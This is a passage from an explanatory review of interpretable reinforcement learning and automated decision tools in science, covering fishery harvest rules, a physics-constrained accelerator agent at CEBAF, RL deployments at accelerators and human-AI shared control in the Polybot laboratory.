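| Network, total weight | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network, total and average weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch, tuning the three numbers in the precautionary rule raised the score by about 11%, and neither network did better than the tuned rule. With 500 simulations per policy, an 11% difference in the average is far too large to be due to chance, although the paper treats these scores as practically equal because they lie within the normal variation between simulations. If the simulation is realistic, an agency that follows this rule could probably gain more by tuning it than by replacing it with a network.

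The exception is the trophy goal, for which the network given average weight scored about 30% higher than any other policy. Because this network had only two inputs, the researchers could plot the share caught against the stock's total weight, with colour showing average weight. The plot showed heavier fishing when the average fish was larger, which makes sense, but also lighter fishing when the stock was very large, which seems backwards.

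A simulated history made the strategy clearer. After an unusually large generation of young fish, the agent held back until they had grown, then fished in a short burst that took up to about three quarters of the available fish. These bursts typically came 8 to 15 years after the large generation. Carl Walters, one of the researchers, had shown in 1969 that fishing in bursts is the best strategy when boats cannot avoid killing fish of all ages. An expert could therefore recognise the strategy, but only after seeing the simulated history as well as the plot.

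Average weight is worth including in a rule when the goal depends on the size of the fish. The researchers had expected it to help with the other two goals as well, but it did not. Very different policies produced nearly the same total catch, so managers can choose one that also suits other aims. Agencies usually simulate a list of candidate rules that analysts have written, so they cannot find a good rule that nobody thought of. A learned policy can suggest new candidates.

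None of the fixed rules used average weight, so the 30% gain may come mostly from the extra information rather than from the network. A short rule such as "stop fishing while the average fish is small" might recover much of the gain. The tuning also missed better settings for the precautionary rule. With very low reference points, this rule is practically a constant share, so the best version should score at least about 96 on trophy fish, but the tuned rule scored 89.

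### The case for rules of thumb

These results give some support to ecologists who prefer simple rules of thumb. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, describe a long disagreement about how to set fishing quotas when nobody knows exactly how many fish there are. Several mathematical studies had concluded that greater uncertainty should lead to larger quotas. Managers mostly ignored this advice and reduced their quotas, for example to 80% of the level that would give the maximum sustainable catch.

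Memarzadeh and Boettiger largely side with the managers' caution. They trace the mathematical result to simplifying assumptions about measurement error. In their simulations and comparisons with historical catches, neither the standard optimal policy nor the 80% rule was enough to prevent collapses when survey errors were moderate. A policy that accounted for those errors left more fish in the water and produced higher economic value.

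A policy with memory can combine many years of surveys into probabilities for the true size of the stock. The walleye policies, both rules and networks, react only to the latest survey. The tie between the tuned rule and the network therefore shows that a network without memory added little when it had the same information as the rule, not that a simple rule matches the best possible policy.

### An equation that constrains an accelerator agent

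Operators of the electron accelerator CEBAF, at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, set the field strength in each of many superconducting cavities. The settings must give the beam the right energy while limiting heat and faults that shut the beam down. Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, trained a separate model to predict the energy from the settings. During training, the algorithm penalises the policy whenever this model predicts an energy outside the permitted range. A standard RL agent would instead receive a penalty in its reward for missing the energy target.

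One version of the model is a neural network. The other is an equation that starts with a library of possible terms, such as each setting and products of settings, and learns a weight for each term. In a simulated section with eight cavities, nearly all the weights shrank to almost zero, which left this equation:

E = 20.08 + 0.69G₀ + 1.48G₁ + 1.55G₂ + 0.74G₃ + 0.25G₄ + 1.13G₅ + 0.90G₆ + 1.29G₇

E is the energy gain in millions of electronvolts (MeV), and each G is a cavity's setting on the simulator's scale. The target is 20.08 MeV, with a tolerance of 0.40. With all settings at zero, raising G₂ by 0.2 adds 0.31 MeV, which is allowed. Raising it by 0.3 adds 0.47 MeV, so the agent would have to lower another cavity's setting to compensate. Colen and colleagues found that the learned weights closely matched the true values in the simulator.

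The learned constraints helped most in the hardest task, a simulation of a complete section with 197 cavities. The table shows how many of eight training runs ended within the permitted energy range:

| Goal | Standard agent | Neural energy model | Energy equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less heat | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Fewer faults | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 8 | 7 |

Using the readable model therefore lost at most one run in eight. When one agent had to handle many different ways of prioritizing heat and faults, the agent with the readable model found settings within the energy range for a wide span of them, while the agent with the neural energy model failed to meet the constraint.

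The results were weaker in other tests. With only eight cavities, the standard agent learned faster and found slightly better settings. With many priorities and 197 cavities, the agent that learns an energy equation hardly improved until that equation had stabilized, and an earlier method that started with an accurate model of the accelerator reached lower heat loads. The simulator also calculates energy as a simple weighted sum, which is close to the easiest case for a method that looks for short equations, and energy use in a real accelerator may not follow such a simple formula.

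The equation also explains only part of the agent. A physicist can check that the agent correctly models how settings affect energy, but the policy that chooses all 197 settings is still a neural network. Anzalone makes the same point in the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (November 2026) and adds that nobody has yet tested the method on the real machine.

### Agents that already run on accelerators

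Other RL agents do run on real accelerators, according to Anzalone's survey. At CERN, an agent learned to correct a beam's path in about half an hour of machine time. At the ARES accelerator in Germany, researchers compared an agent with two experienced operators. The operators ended slightly closer to the target but took roughly ten times as long. An agent at the KARA storage ring, also in Germany, makes each decision in 2.8 microseconds, too quickly for anyone to review it.

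None of the deployments in the survey evaluated an explanation of the learned policy or offered a formal safety guarantee. The usual protections are penalties for dangerous actions, limits on how far a setting can move, and a reset when the agent exceeds those limits. These controls are useful, but they don't let an operator check the agent's reasoning in advance.

Anzalone suggests distilling such a policy into a simple formula that converts readings of the beam's position into magnet corrections. Operators could compare the formula with the table of magnet effects they already use for this task. This seems promising for domain experts because they would be checking familiar quantities. It is uncertain how closely a simple formula could match the agent where the agent outperforms conventional methods. Some agents have also stopped working well after weeks or months because the machine had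 changed.

### Sharing decisions with an automated laboratory

Polybot, an automated laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, makes and tests electronic materials. *Adaptive AI decision interface for autonomous electronic material discovery* (Dai, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes its work on a polymer that conducts both ions and electrons, a property useful for biosensors. The robot coats a film, builds a transistor from it and measures how well it conducts. The software then chooses the next film's coating speed, temperature, concentration and surface pattern from 4,320 possible combinations.

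The algorithm is Bayesian optimisation, the same method as in the egg-cooking experiment, and not reinforcement learning. Each film is a separate trial that does not change the conditions for the next one, so there is no policy to read. The project is still relevant because of how people and software divide the decisions:

1. The optimiser chooses experiments, and the robot carries them out.
2. A second program, the "AI advisor", tracks whether results are still improving.
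3. After each result, it compares several prediction models and estimates how much each setting matters.
4. Scientists watch these analyses on a live display and can change the prediction model or the range of settings.

After 12 experiments chosen by the optimiser, the results stopped improving. The adviser flagged the decline and recommended a different prediction model. The scientists made the switch and narrowed the range of settings. About 20 experiments later, Polybot produced its best film. The size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison:

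| Best film compared with | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Films made by spin coating, a common method | 150% |
| The best of the 21 films made to start the search | 50% |
| The best film before the switch | About 30% |

The widely reported 150% figure therefore includes the benefit of a different coating method and of the whole search. The 30% figure is closer to the effect of the adviser and the scientists' changes. Dai and colleagues also continued the search with the old prediction model, and the results kept getting worse. This is good evidence that the switch helped, though only in one search for one polymer. The adviser had recommended the new model, so the comparison does not show how much human judgement added. Comparing against a version that accepted every recommendation automatically would help to measure this.

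The scientists did learn about the polymer from a closer study of ten films, which linked better charge storage to wider spacing between its crystal layers and a larger internal surface area. Other chemists can test these findings without knowing how the optimiser works. For many scientists this may be the more valuable kind of understanding, but it is different from being able to predict what the optimiser will do next.

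Information also flows mainly from the software to the people. Scientists can override the optimiser but cannot yet teach it their reasons for doing so. In Paul Dailing's article for the University of Chicago, *“AI advisor” helps self-driving labs share control* (2025), Henry Chan, one of the project's leaders, calls the interaction "mostly one-way" and says he would like future versions to learn from what the scientists do.

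### What scientists want from such agents

Most of the evidence on this question comes from the researchers who build the tools. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues report that another way to simplify policies, describing states by separate variables, became too complex for their experts with more than about ten variables. Anzalone expects accelerator operators to hand over control only if they can check that an agent's decisions follow from physics. Chan wants software that adapts to its users.

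These are informed opinions, and they point to different tools: a smaller policy, a checkable link to known physics, and a way to teach the software. But the main papers on K-MDPs, walleye, CEBAF and Polybot do not report interviews or surveys asking the intended users which of these they need. Fisheries agencies could ask when they decide how to score a harvest rule, because they normally involve fishers and other interested groups in that decision. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues left this consultation out of their study and used three simple goals instead.
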